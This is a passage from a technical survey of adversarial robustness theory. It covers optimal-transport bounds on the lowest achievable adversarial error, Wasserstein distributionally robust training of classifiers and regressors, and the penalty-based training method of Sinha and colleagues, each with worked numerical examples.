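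In Euclidean space, a worst pair of distributions and a best classifier both exist, and neither the adversary nor the learner gains by changing its choice alone. The theorem also holds in more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, though there the learner may only be able to approach the minimum error, not reach it. Midpoints matter because the definition of the cost c_ε relies on the adversary being able to move two points 2ε apart to the same place. If all distinct points are at distance 1 from each other and ε = 0.5, c_ε counts every pair as a conflict even though the adversary can't move anything.

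Pydi and Jog extend the result to classes of unequal size. The minimum error is then the largest amount of probability in one class that a plan can pair with conflicting probability in the other. It never exceeds the smaller class's share, because a classifier can predict the larger class for every input.

### Trained networks against the bound

To see how close real networks come to the bound, Bhagoji and colleagues computed it for two classes in each of three image collections: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images from each class and limited the attack by Euclidean distance. They compared the bound with networks adversarially trained with a gradient attack of at least 10 steps, and attacked these networks in the same way on the same images.

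| Collection | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Radius beyond which training failed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3-layer convolutional | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Even where training converged, the networks' adversarial error was above the minimum, and the gap widened as the radius grew. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10. Training also failed at the smallest radius on that dataset, even though the minimum reached 1/2 at a much larger radius than on the other two. The true gaps are probably wider, since a stronger attack might have found more errors. Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that training fails when the attack can move much of the data close to the decision boundary.

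When the adversary can change each pixel by only a limited amount, the bound is almost always 0 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It jumps to 1/2 only when the limit is 0.5, half the range of pixel values, because the adversary can then turn every image into the same uniform gray.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the minimum error also depends on whether the adversary can move more than two examples to the same point. Suppose three equally weighted examples, one from each of three classes, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1. At ε = 0.55, the adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three, because the center is 0.577 from each corner. A classifier that guesses evenly between the two possible classes at each shared point is right half the time on every example, which gives the minimum error of 1/2. At ε = 0.6, the adversary can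 move all three to the center, and the minimum error rises to 2/3.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, handle such cases with a conflict hypergraph. Its vertices are the training examples, and its hyperedges are the sets of examples, all from different classes, that the adversary can move to a common point. Let p_v be the weight of example v, and let q_v be the probability that the classifier gets it right under the worst attack. The best classifier solves a linear program:

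maximize Σ_v p_v q_v  subject to  q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e

The constraints hold because the probabilities a classifier gives to different classes at one point sum to at most 1. The minimum error is 1 minus the maximum.

A classifier sometimes has to randomize its guesses to reach the lowest error. In the triangle at ε = 0.55, a classifier that always gives the same label to the same input can protect only one example, so its error is 2/3 instead of the 1/2 that randomizing achieves. Randomizing never helps when there are only two classes. With more classes, finding the best deterministic classifier requires finding a largest conflict-free set of examples, which is NP-hard.

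*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* by García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reaches the same number from the adversary's side. A classifier can be right about only one class at any location, so the adversary tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible. This is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which couples several distributions at once. For finite data, the adversary divides the weight of each example among groups whose members can be moved to the same point, and minimizes the total weight of the groups. The eight-point example has three pairs and two single points, with each group having weight 1/8, so the total is 5/8 and the error is 3/8. This linear program is the dual of the classifier's, so the two have the same optimal value.

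The obstacle is size. With ten classes of 5,000 images each, as in CIFAR-10, there are about 10³⁷ sets to consider as possible hyperedges. Both groups of researchers therefore truncate the problem, keeping only groups of at most L examples. Truncation limits the adversary, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. It can be too low by at most

Σ_{k > L} (k/L − 1) × (weight that the best attack puts on groups of k)

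For the triangle at ε = 0.6, the best attack puts weight 1/3 on a single group of three. With L = 2, the formula gives ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, which is exactly the difference between the truncated answer, 1/2, and the true answer, 2/3. García Trillos and colleagues solve the truncated problem either as a linear program or with a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which adds an entropy term to smooth the problem and then adjusts one class at a time. The computation it needs grows with the number of groups that can meet. With K classes and n examples per class, that number is at most of order n^L instead of n^K.

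### Measured bounds for several classes

Larger groups seem to have little effect on the bound in practice at moderate radii. García Trillos and colleagues took 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the minimum error was below 0.3, groups of two and groups of three gave nearly the same bounds. Dai and colleagues used the full training sets. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, they counted 3 million possible groups of three and 10 million of four, none of which changed the bound.

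Dai and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the minimum error, using a theorem that guarantees a large conflict-free set when most examples have few conflicts. At small radii, their upper and lower bounds are almost equal. The upper bound starts to rise sharply at a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true minimum is less certain beyond those points. Solving each pair of classes separately and combining the answers takes less computation but gives a much looser lower bound.

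Trained networks have errors far above these minima. On a three-class problem with 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) couldn't get the error much below 0.6 at a radius where the minimum is near 0 and random guessing would give 0.67. Larger networks helped slightly at small radii and not at all at larger ones. With ten classes, adversarially trained networks had errors well above even the upper bound on the minimum.

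Dai and colleagues make the same comparison with the best certified models, for which a proof limits the error under any attack of the given size:

| Collection | Radius | Certified error of the best model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

This comparison exaggerates the gap because a certified error is an upper bound on a model's adversarial error, and because leaderboards usually measure it on test images, while the zeros are for training images.

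### Why a sample can give a bound of zero

A bound of 0 on a training set means that some function classifies every training image correctly under attack. That function may only memorize a ball around each image and fail on new images. The minimum error for the distribution the sample came from can be much higher.

Two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, illustrate this. The noise has unit variance in every direction, and the means are 4 apart. By the Gaussian formula, the minimum error is 2.3% without an attack, 6.7% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 50% at a radius of 2. But two random examples from different classes are typically about 78 apart, because small differences in thousands of coordinates add up. With 2,000 examples per class, very probably no such pair is closer than 70, so the sample bound stays at 0 up to a radius of 35, even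 though the true minimum error is already 50% at a radius of 2.

For any distribution, the sample value is too low on average. The classifier that minimizes error on a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution, whose average sample error equals its true error. Because replacing one of n examples also changes the minimum by at most 1/n, McDiarmid's inequality implies that the sample value exceeds the population value by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). For 4,000 random examples and t = 0.03, that probability is less than 0.1%, so a sample bound of 0.2 would be strong evidence that no classifier can get its adversarial error below 0.17. A sample bound of 0 would not rule out any level of adversarial error.

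This weakens the conclusions researchers draw from low bounds. Bhagoji and colleagues infer from the large radius needed on CIFAR-10 that its classes are better separated than MNIST's. The radius may also be large because photographs vary in more ways than handwritten digits, so 2,000 of them cover their class more sparsely. Likewise, the gaps Dai and colleagues found show that training fails to fit the training images robustly, but not how much improvement is possible on new images.

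Kim and Kwon give two central limit theorems that describe the sampling error more precisely. Neither applies to the hard limit ε in general, because the minimum error can jump under that limit. In one of their examples, the adversary can just barely move three classes to a common point, and the minimum error is 2/3. Moving one class even slightly farther away lowers it to 1/3. They therefore replace the hard limit with a smooth penalty such as (d(x, x′)/ε)^p with p > 1, which approaches the hard limit as p grows.

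Let Rₙ be the lowest risk on n random examples, after subtracting the adversary's cost. If the dual of the transport problem has a unique solution g, then

√n (Rₙ − E[Rₙ]) → N(0, Var g(x, y)) in distribution

Here g(x, y) is the probability that the best classifier gets example (x, y) right after the worst move, plus the cost of that move. Uniqueness has been proved for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided the best attack leaves some of the data unpaired. Since g lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so with 4,000 examples the standard error of Rₙ is at most about 0.8 percentage points. However, the theorem describes only how Rₙ varies around its average over samples, E[Rₙ], which can be far below the population value. In the 3,072-dimensional example, almost all of the error is this bias, and repeating the experiment with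 new samples wouldn't reveal it.

Their other theorem removes the bias from the formula by adding random noise to the inputs. The difference between the lowest risk on the noisy sample and the lowest risk on the noisy population is then approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The theorem applies to the noisy data rather than the original data, and because it is a limit theorem, it gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good.

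The best classifier for the sample may do worse on the population than the best classifier overall. Kim and Kwon also show that this gap is at most a constant times the W₁ distance between the sample and the population. In D ≥ 3 dimensions, their bound on the average gap shrinks like n^(−1/D), the same slow rate as for W∞ apart from a logarithmic factor.

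## Wasserstein balls of finite order, where examples share one budget

In a Wasserstein ball of finite order p, the adversary can transfer allowance from one example to another, which the pointwise adversary in the four-point example could not do. Staib and Jegelka write its problem as a joint perturbation of the whole training set:

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)  subject to  (1/n) Σᵢ d(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ)^p ≤ ε^p

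The pointwise adversary has a separate constraint for each example, while this adversary has a single budget for all examples. If every other example stays in place, one example can move as far as n^(1/p) × ε. For MNIST's 60,000 training images and ε = 0.1, that distance is about 24.5 for p = 2 and 6,000 for p = 1.

The adversary's best strategy is to use the budget where moving an example raises the loss most. Under cross-entropy, it uses little on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently, because the loss is nearly flat around them. It uses more on examples near the decision boundary and on examples the model already misclassifies. The loss is steep around the misclassified examples, but moving them further causes no new errors.

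### Why the worst case may split an example

The joint-perturbation problem moves each example as a whole, but a distribution in the ball can split an example's mass between two places. The joint-perturbation value is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) shows this for any loss. Staib and Jegelka prove that the gap is at most LD/n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input and D is the farthest that any point moves.

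The bound is useful only if D is limited. Suppose the dataset is a single point at 0, the loss is max(0, x − 1), p = 1 and ε = 0.5. Moving the whole point to 0.5 leaves the loss at 0. Moving a share s of its mass to 0.5/s uses the same budget and gives an expected loss of s(0.5/s − 1) = 0.5 − s. The loss approaches 0.5 as s shrinks, but no distribution reaches that value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, mass can move only a limited distance, so the shortfall shrinks as n grows.

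Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits the mass of at most one example. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* derives this from linear programming. Some worst-case distribution sends each example's mass to at most two destinations. Once these are fixed, the adversary only has to choose the share that goes to each. The expected loss and the transport cost are both linear in these shares, and only the budget links the examples. Such a linear program has an optimal solution with at most one share strictly between 0 and 1. If two examples were split, the adversary could shift budget from one to the other, without lowering the loss, until one was no longer split.

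The same paper shows how to approximate the exact worst case by replacing each example with K copies, each with 1/K of its weight, and moving each copy as a whole. The resulting value approaches the worst case as K grows.

### The error rate as a knapsack problem

If the loss is the error rate, moving an example helps the adversary only if the example reaches an input that the model gets wrong. The adversary therefore either leaves mass in place or moves it to the nearest such input. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, point out that this is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity and may take part of an item. Let dᵢ be the distance from example i to the nearest error and vᵢ the mass that the adversary moves there:

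maximize Σᵢ vᵢ  subject to  Σᵢ vᵢ dᵢ^p ≤ ε^p and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1/n

Every unit of mass adds the same amount to the error rate, so the adversary should move the nearest example first, then the next nearest, and so on. If the budget runs out, it moves only part of the last one's mass.

In the four-point dataset, the classifier outputs "positive" above 0, so the examples are at distances 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 3 from the nearest error. At ε = 0.5, the budget is 0.5² = 0.25 for W₂ and 0.5 for W₁. Moving all the mass of an example a distance d uses ¼d² of the budget under W₂ and ¼d under W₁.

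| Distance to error | W₂: cost of full move | W₂: mass moved | W₁: cost of full move | W₁: mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| Worst-case error | | **0.65** | | **0.767** |

Under W₂, the two nearest points use 0.10 of the budget and leave 0.15. Moving all of the third point's mass would take 0.25, so the adversary moves only a mass of 0.15/1² = 0.15. Under W₁, the three nearest points use 0.45 and leave 0.05, which is enough to move a mass of 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017 from the point at 3.0.

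If the adversary couldn't split examples, the errors would be 0.5 for W₂ and 0.75 for W₁. Five copies of each example make the W₂ answer exact, because moving three of the five copies of the point at 1.0 uses up the remaining budget.

As p grows, the worst-case error approaches the pointwise value of 0.25. Above about p = 7.6, the budget is too small for the adversary to move all the mass at 0.6, and the error is roughly 0.25 + (5/6)^p. At p = 20, this is 0.276.

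### Equal radii do not mean equally strong attackers

At a radius of 0.5, the W∞, W₂ and W₁ adversaries cause errors of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.767. The table shows the smallest radius each adversary needs to reach a given error on the same four points.

| Error rate | W₁ radius | W₂ radius | W∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
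| 1 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the radii are the mean, the root mean square and the maximum of the four distances. No fixed factor converts one kind of radius into another, because the ratio depends on both the data and the model. The W∞ radius is four times the W₁ radius in the first row but about 2.2 times in the third. Two networks trained at ε = 0.1, one with W₂ DRO and the other with adversarial training, are therefore trained against attackers of different strength.

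A finite-order adversary can also cause some errors at any positive radius. The classifier with its threshold at −5 has an adversarial error of 0 at ε = 0.5, because an example must move at least 5.2 to be misclassified. With the same radius, a W₁ adversary can move 0.5/5.2 = 9.6% of the mass that far, and a W₂ adversary can move 0.5²/5.2² = 0.9%.

### Which classifier the budget favors

A finite-order adversary's success depends on how far the examples are from an error, so it can distinguish classifiers that a pointwise adversary can't. If we add a fifth example at −2, labeled "negative", and give all five equal weight, every threshold between −1.9 and 0.1 has an adversarial error of 0 at ε = 0.1, and adversarial training doesn't favor any of them. The worst-case error over the W₁ ball of the same radius is 30% for a threshold at 0 but only 0.1/1.1 = 9.1% for a threshold at −0.9. This is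 the lowest worst-case error of any threshold, because −0.9 is halfway between the classes, 1.1 from the nearest example on each side.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this holds generally for small radii. Among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, W₁ DRO on the error rate picks the one with the largest margin, which is the shortest distance a correctly classified example must move to become misclassified. If some classifier makes no training errors and the examples have equal weight, the radius has to be below the largest margin divided by n. This limit is 0.22 in the five-point example, but with 60,000 examples it is only 1/60,000 of the margin.

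At larger radii, W₁ DRO maximizes an average distance to an error instead of the smallest one. The average is taken over the share ρ of the data closest to an error, where ρ is the lowest worst-case error that any classifier can reach. In finance, such an average over the worst outcomes is called the conditional value-at-risk. For any given classifier, the worst-case error is the share of closest data that, multiplied by its average distance to an error, equals ε. In the four-point example, the closest 76.7% of the mass is 0.652 from an error on average, and 0.767 × 0.652 = 0.5. Adversarial training, by contrast, only counts the examples within ε of an error, so moving an example from 1.1ε to 10ε away doesn't change its objective.

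### Training a network against a shared budget

For a neural network, the difficulty is that the budget covers the whole dataset while training uses small batches. Staib and Jegelka handle this by storing a budget εᵢ for each example, initially equal to ε. Each training step then does the following:

1. Draw a batch of examples and add up their budgets, each raised to the power p.
2. Attack the batch jointly, keeping the sum of the p-th powers of the distances moved within this total.
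3. Store the distance that each example moved as its new budget.
4. Update θ using the altered examples.

Each batch redistributes only its own budget, so the total for the dataset never exceeds its original limit. As new batches combine different examples, budget can gradually shift to the most vulnerable examples. This requires storing one extra number per example, since the altered images can be discarded.

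The joint attack has a closed form if one treats the loss as linear near each input, as the fast gradient sign method does. Let aᵢ be the largest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of distance from example i. The best budgets are then proportional to aᵢ^(1/(p−1)) for any finite p above 1. For a batch of two examples with slopes of 1 and 4 and initial budgets of 0.1, this gives:

| Order p | Budget at slope 1 | Budget at slope 4 |
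|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.121 |
| 7 | 0.085 | 0.108 |
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Staib and Jegelka found the same pattern when they trained networks on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and orders p = 2, 3, 4 and 7, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. As p grew, the budgets of individual examples concentrated around 0.1, and the networks' test error under attack approached that of a network trained with the fast gradient sign method.

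They also compared six training methods by attacking the networks with an iterated gradient attack that limited how much each pixel could change. Ordinary training did worst. The one-step version of their W₂ method was about as good as the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, which the next section explains, and a version with 15 steps per batch was better than both. One-step adversarial training was about as good as the 15-step W₂ method, and adversarial training with the iterated attack did best.

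This is consistent with the theorem that a W₂ adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise one of the same radius, because W₂ training minimizes only an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Staib and Jegelka suggest that the W₂ model may accept more pointwise loss to withstand the stronger adversary, or that their algorithm didn't reach the optimum. The test also favored the iterated method, which had trained against the same kind of attack. A fairer test of W₂ training would have included an attack with a shared budget. The ranking was similar under an attack limited by Euclidean distance, but that attack was still pointwise.

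With small batches, the one-step version of the method was unstable and had poor accuracy on clean images. The authors suspect that larger batches help because they let the algorithm reassign more budgets at once. In the main comparison, they used batches of 512 images for the one-step W₂ method and 128 for the others.

### Linear classifiers

For linear models, we can compare the two kinds of training exactly, without relying on an approximate attack. A linear classifier predicts a label of ±1 from the sign of its score w·x + b. If the true label is y, the margin in units of the score is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. Moving the input by a distance t can lower m by at most t‖w‖∗, where the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest change in the score that a move of length 1 can cause. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of w if d is the Euclidean distance, and the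 sum of the absolute weights if d is the largest change to any coordinate.

Let L(m) be the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), used in support vector machines, or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The two worst-case losses are

adversarial training:  (1/n) Σᵢ L(mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗)

W₁ DRO:  (1/n) Σᵢ L(mᵢ) + ε‖w‖∗

Adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from every margin inside the loss, whereas W₁ DRO adds the same term to the average loss. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) proves the W₁ formula for a label-preserving cost and inputs that can take any real values.

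The formula follows from the slopes of the losses. Neither loss rises by more than 1 when the margin falls by 1, so moving mass an average distance of ε can raise the average loss by at most ε‖w‖∗. The adversary can reach or approach this bound by moving a small share of one example very far in the worst direction, where the slope is 1 or close to it. Under the logistic loss, the slope approaches 1 but never reaches it, so there is no worst-case distribution. Under the hinge loss, the adversary can reach the bound without splitting any example if at least one has a margin below 1.

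Suppose there are two examples with margins 0 and 3, and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.5:

| Loss | Ordinary | Adversarial training | W₁ DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Logistic | 0.371 | 0.526 | 0.871 |

The pointwise adversary lowers the second margin from 3 to 2.5, which doesn't change its hinge loss. The W₁ adversary uses the whole budget on the first example, lowering its margin from 0 to −1. A W₂ adversary also changes only the first example, but its constraint on squared distance limits the reduction to 0.707, giving an average hinge loss of 0.854. If both margins were at most 1, all three adversaries would cause the same hinge loss, because the loss would rise at the same rate wherever they used the budget.

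The two objectives can also lead to very different weights. Suppose a classifier gets every training example right, and every example is more than ε from the decision boundary. Then every mᵢ − ε‖w‖∗ is positive, and multiplying w and b by a large number drives the adversarial logistic loss towards 0. Adversarial training therefore has no finite solution and keeps increasing the weights. W₁ DRO penalizes large weights even when a pointwise attacker can't cause any misclassification, which prevents the weights from growing without limit.

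Regularization, which adds a norm of the weights to the loss, is a standard remedy for overfitting, and W₁ DRO gives a new justification for it in these models. The common choice is the squared Euclidean norm, which doesn't come from a W₁ ball. But Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every radius there is a coefficient on the squared norm that gives the same classifier, and vice versa. Training a linear support vector machine in the usual way therefore solves a W₁ problem for some ε.

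The assumption about inputs doesn't hold for images whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The adversary then can't move mass arbitrarily far, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the hinge-loss problem is still a convex program when inputs are restricted to a closed convex set, but no longer reduces to a simple penalty.

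Replacing the surrogate loss with the error rate changes the formula again. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that minimizing the worst-case error over the W₁ ball is equivalent to

minimize over w and b:  (1/n) Σᵢ min{1, max(0, 1 − mᵢ)} + ε‖w‖∗

This loss, called the ramp loss, is the hinge loss capped at 1, so a mislabeled example can't dominate the average however far it is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, this made the classifier less sensitive to mislabeled points than the hinge loss did. The cap also makes the problem nonconvex, but standard descent methods still seemed to find the global minimum, and the paper proves that there are no other stationary points for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

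### Linear regression

With squared loss, a W₁ ball is too large to be useful. Moving a share s of the mass a distance of ε/s satisfies the W₁ budget, but it adds about ‖w‖∗² × s × (ε/s)² = ‖w‖∗²ε²/s to the squared loss, which grows without limit as s shrinks. The same happens for every order below 2, so the worst-case loss is infinite unless all the weights are zero. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) therefore studies orders from 2 to infinity. It assumes that the inputs can take any real values and that the adversary can't change the outputs.

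Let rᵢ be the residual, the difference between the prediction and the observed output. They prove that the worst-case loss over the W_p ball is exactly

max (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²  subject to  tᵢ ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ ε^p

This is adversarial training with a separate radius tᵢ for each example and a shared budget for the radii. It is also the joint-perturbation problem, which is exact here because the adversary gains nothing by splitting an example. Writing a = ε‖w‖∗, the two extreme cases are

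adversarial training (p = ∞):  mean of (|r| + a)²

W₂ DRO:  (root mean square of r, plus a)²

For two examples with residuals of 0 and 2 and a = 0.5, adversarial training gives (0.5² + 2.5²)/2 = 3.25. The root mean square of the residuals is √2, so W₂ DRO gives (√2 + 0.5)² ≈ 3.66. The W₂ adversary moves each example in proportion to its residual, so it leaves the first example alone and increases the second residual from 2 to 2.707, which also gives 2.707²/2 ≈ 3.66. At p = 4, the worst-case loss is about 3.39.

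Expanding the squares shows where the difference comes from:

adversarial training:  mean of r² + 2a × (mean of |r|) + a²

W₂ DRO:  mean of r² + 2a × (root mean square of r) + a²

The two are equal when all residuals have the same size, and W₂ DRO is larger otherwise. For normally distributed residuals with mean zero, the mean of |r| is about 80% of the root mean square, so the middle terms differ by about a fifth.

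The W₂ objective is the square of a sum, the root-mean-square residual plus ε‖w‖∗, so the same weights minimize both the objective and the sum. If the size of each perturbation is measured by its largest change to any coordinate, minimizing the sum is the square-root lasso, a regression method that tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

For the absolute loss |r|, the worst case is the mean of |r| plus a for every order p, because each unit of distance adds the same amount to the loss whichever example it moves. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, study a version of this loss that weights each unit of error by α when the prediction is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. Minimizing it estimates the α-quantile of the output, such as the level that demand stays below 90% of the time.

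Their adversary can change both inputs and outputs, so the weight vector in the penalty has an extra entry of −1 for the output. With the intercept optimized, the adversary adds c × ε‖(w, −1)‖∗ to the loss. For α = 0.9, c is 0.9 for W₁, 0.3 for W₂ and 0.18 for W∞, so at the same radius the W₁ penalty is five times the pointwise (W∞) penalty. For the median (α = 0.5), c is 0.5 in all three cases.

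Up to shifting and rescaling, this is the only convex loss for which they find an exact penalty of this kind when p is above 1. Even for this loss, DRO gives the same slopes as penalized regression but a different intercept, which is higher by about 1.33 × ε‖(w, −1)‖∗ for W₂ and α = 0.9.

### How much the order matters in regression

Stefansson and colleagues find little sign that the choice of p affects the accuracy of the fitted models, even though the worst-case loss depends on it. They assume that the outputs come from a true linear model plus Gaussian noise, and they measure the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs. With a suitable radius, this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for every order from 2 to infinity. It shrinks like 1/n if the inputs are not too strongly correlated and distance is measured as the largest change to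 any coordinate. The radius that gives these rates is proportional to √(log D / n) for D input features, and it doesn't depend on the noise level, which is usually unknown.

The paper's simulations showed the predicted rates for orders p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. They measured accuracy on unperturbed inputs, so they don't show which order protects best against an attack. The theoretical rates are also upper bounds, and the paper leaves open whether the order makes a large difference on some datasets.

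The order does affect what happens at very small and very large radii. When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly, noise included. Below a threshold radius, the robust solution is the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. This threshold is the same for every order above 2 and usually higher for W₂. The expanded formulas suggest why W₂ differs from adversarial training. Both have a loss of a² at a perfect fit, but W₂ DRO penalizes residuals more, because their root mean square is at least as large as their mean size.

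At the other extreme, the best model ignores the inputs and sets every weight to zero. This happens when

ε ≥ ‖(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / (mean of |y|^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The denominator is the root mean square of the outputs for W₂ DRO and their mean absolute value for adversarial training. If the outputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the model fitted by W₂ DRO therefore stops depending on the inputs at a radius about 20% smaller than the model fitted by adversarial training does.

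## Training with a Wasserstein penalty and the certificate it gives

A shared budget makes neural networks harder to train, because the attack on each example depends on the attacks on all the others. Sinha and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the limit on transport cost with a penalty. The adversary may move any example any distance, but γ times the transport cost is subtracted from the loss it maximizes.

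### From a budget to a price

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z. In most of their work, this is the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, with labels fixed. The robust surrogate of the loss is

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

This is the largest value of the loss minus the transport penalty that the adversary can reach by moving one example. It is never below the ordinary loss, because the penalty is zero when the example stays in place.

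A duality theorem connects this price to the Wasserstein ball. Let W_c(P, Q) be the smallest average cost of carrying P onto Q. For continuous losses and costs, and any ρ above 0,

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] : W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ }  =  inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; z)] }

With squared distance as the cost, the left side is the worst case over a W₂ ball of radius ε, where ρ = ε².

The upper bound in the theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a plan carries P onto some Q in the ball and moves mass from z₀ to z. By the definition of the surrogate, the loss at z is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γ c(z, z₀). Averaging over the plan shows that E_Q[ℓ] is at most E_P[φ_γ] + γρ, so every γ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst case. It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the bound exact.

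The four-point dataset illustrates this. The loss is the error rate, which isn't continuous, but the formula still holds. An example at distance d from the nearest error has a surrogate of max(0, 1 − γd²), and ε = 0.5 gives ρ = 0.25:

| γ | Surrogates of the four examples | Average surrogate | γρ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.82, 0.5, 0 | 0.575 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.96, 0.64, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | **0.65** |
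| 2 | 0.92, 0.28, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The lowest bound, 0.65, equals the worst-case error from the knapsack calculation. At γ = 1, the penalty for moving the example at 1.0 exactly equals the resulting increase in error, so moving only part of it can be optimal for the adversary.

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ, rather than searching for the best γ at a given radius, and minimize the average surrogate over the training set. By a companion result, this average equals the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] − γW_c(Pₙ, Q) over all distributions Q. Fixing γ lets the adversary's problem be solved one example at a time, but the learner can no longer set the radius directly. The average transport cost of the attacks, ρ̂, is known only after training, so getting a particular radius, such as one chosen from data, requires adjusting γ until √ρ̂ matches it.

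### The training loop

Each step of training does the following:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from that example, use gradient ascent to increase the loss minus γ times the transport cost.
3. Hold the attacked example fixed and change θ to reduce the loss on it.

The third step can treat the attacked example as fixed, even though the best attack depends on θ. At the maximum, a small shift in the attacked example has no first-order effect on the surrogate, so the surrogate's gradient in θ is the loss's gradient in θ at the attacked example.

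The loop closely resembles adversarial training with an iterated attack. There, the attack returns any input that leaves the ball of radius ε to the ball. Here, the penalty pulls the input back towards its original position, and the pull grows with distance. (Softened versions of TRADES use a similar penalty.) With squared distance as the cost, an attack that reaches a maximum satisfies

x − x₀ = ∇ₓℓ / (2γ)

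where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss at the attacked input x. Examples therefore move in proportion to the slope of the loss, as they do under a shared W₂ budget when the loss is nearly linear.

### Why the price has to be high

Gradient ascent can miss the best attack by getting stuck at a lower peak. A large enough γ prevents this if the loss is smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then has upward curvature of at most L, and when the cost is half the squared distance, subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ exceeds L, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate. If the cost is the full squared distance, γ only has to exceed L/2.

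Under this condition, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point of the robust objective at the usual rate for nonconvex problems, with the average squared gradient shrinking like 1/√T over T steps. Stopping each attack slightly short of its maximum adds an error that doesn't shrink with T and that grows as γ approaches L, where the maximum becomes flat and hard to locate.

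Consider a single number z₀ = 1 with loss z²/2 and cost (z − z₀)²/2, so that L = 1. At γ = 2, the adversary maximizes z²/2 − (z − 1)². The derivative is z − 2(z − 1), which is zero at z = 2. The attacked loss is 2 and the transport cost is 0.5, so the surrogate is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Other prices give:

| γ | Attack moves to | Transport cost | Surrogate | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.605 |
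| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 or less | no limit | no limit | infinite | no limit |

At γ = 1, the squared terms cancel and leave z − 1/2, which grows without bound as z increases. Pixel values are bounded, so the surrogate of an image classifier usually stays finite even when γ is below the threshold, but the adversary's maximization problem may then have many local maxima.

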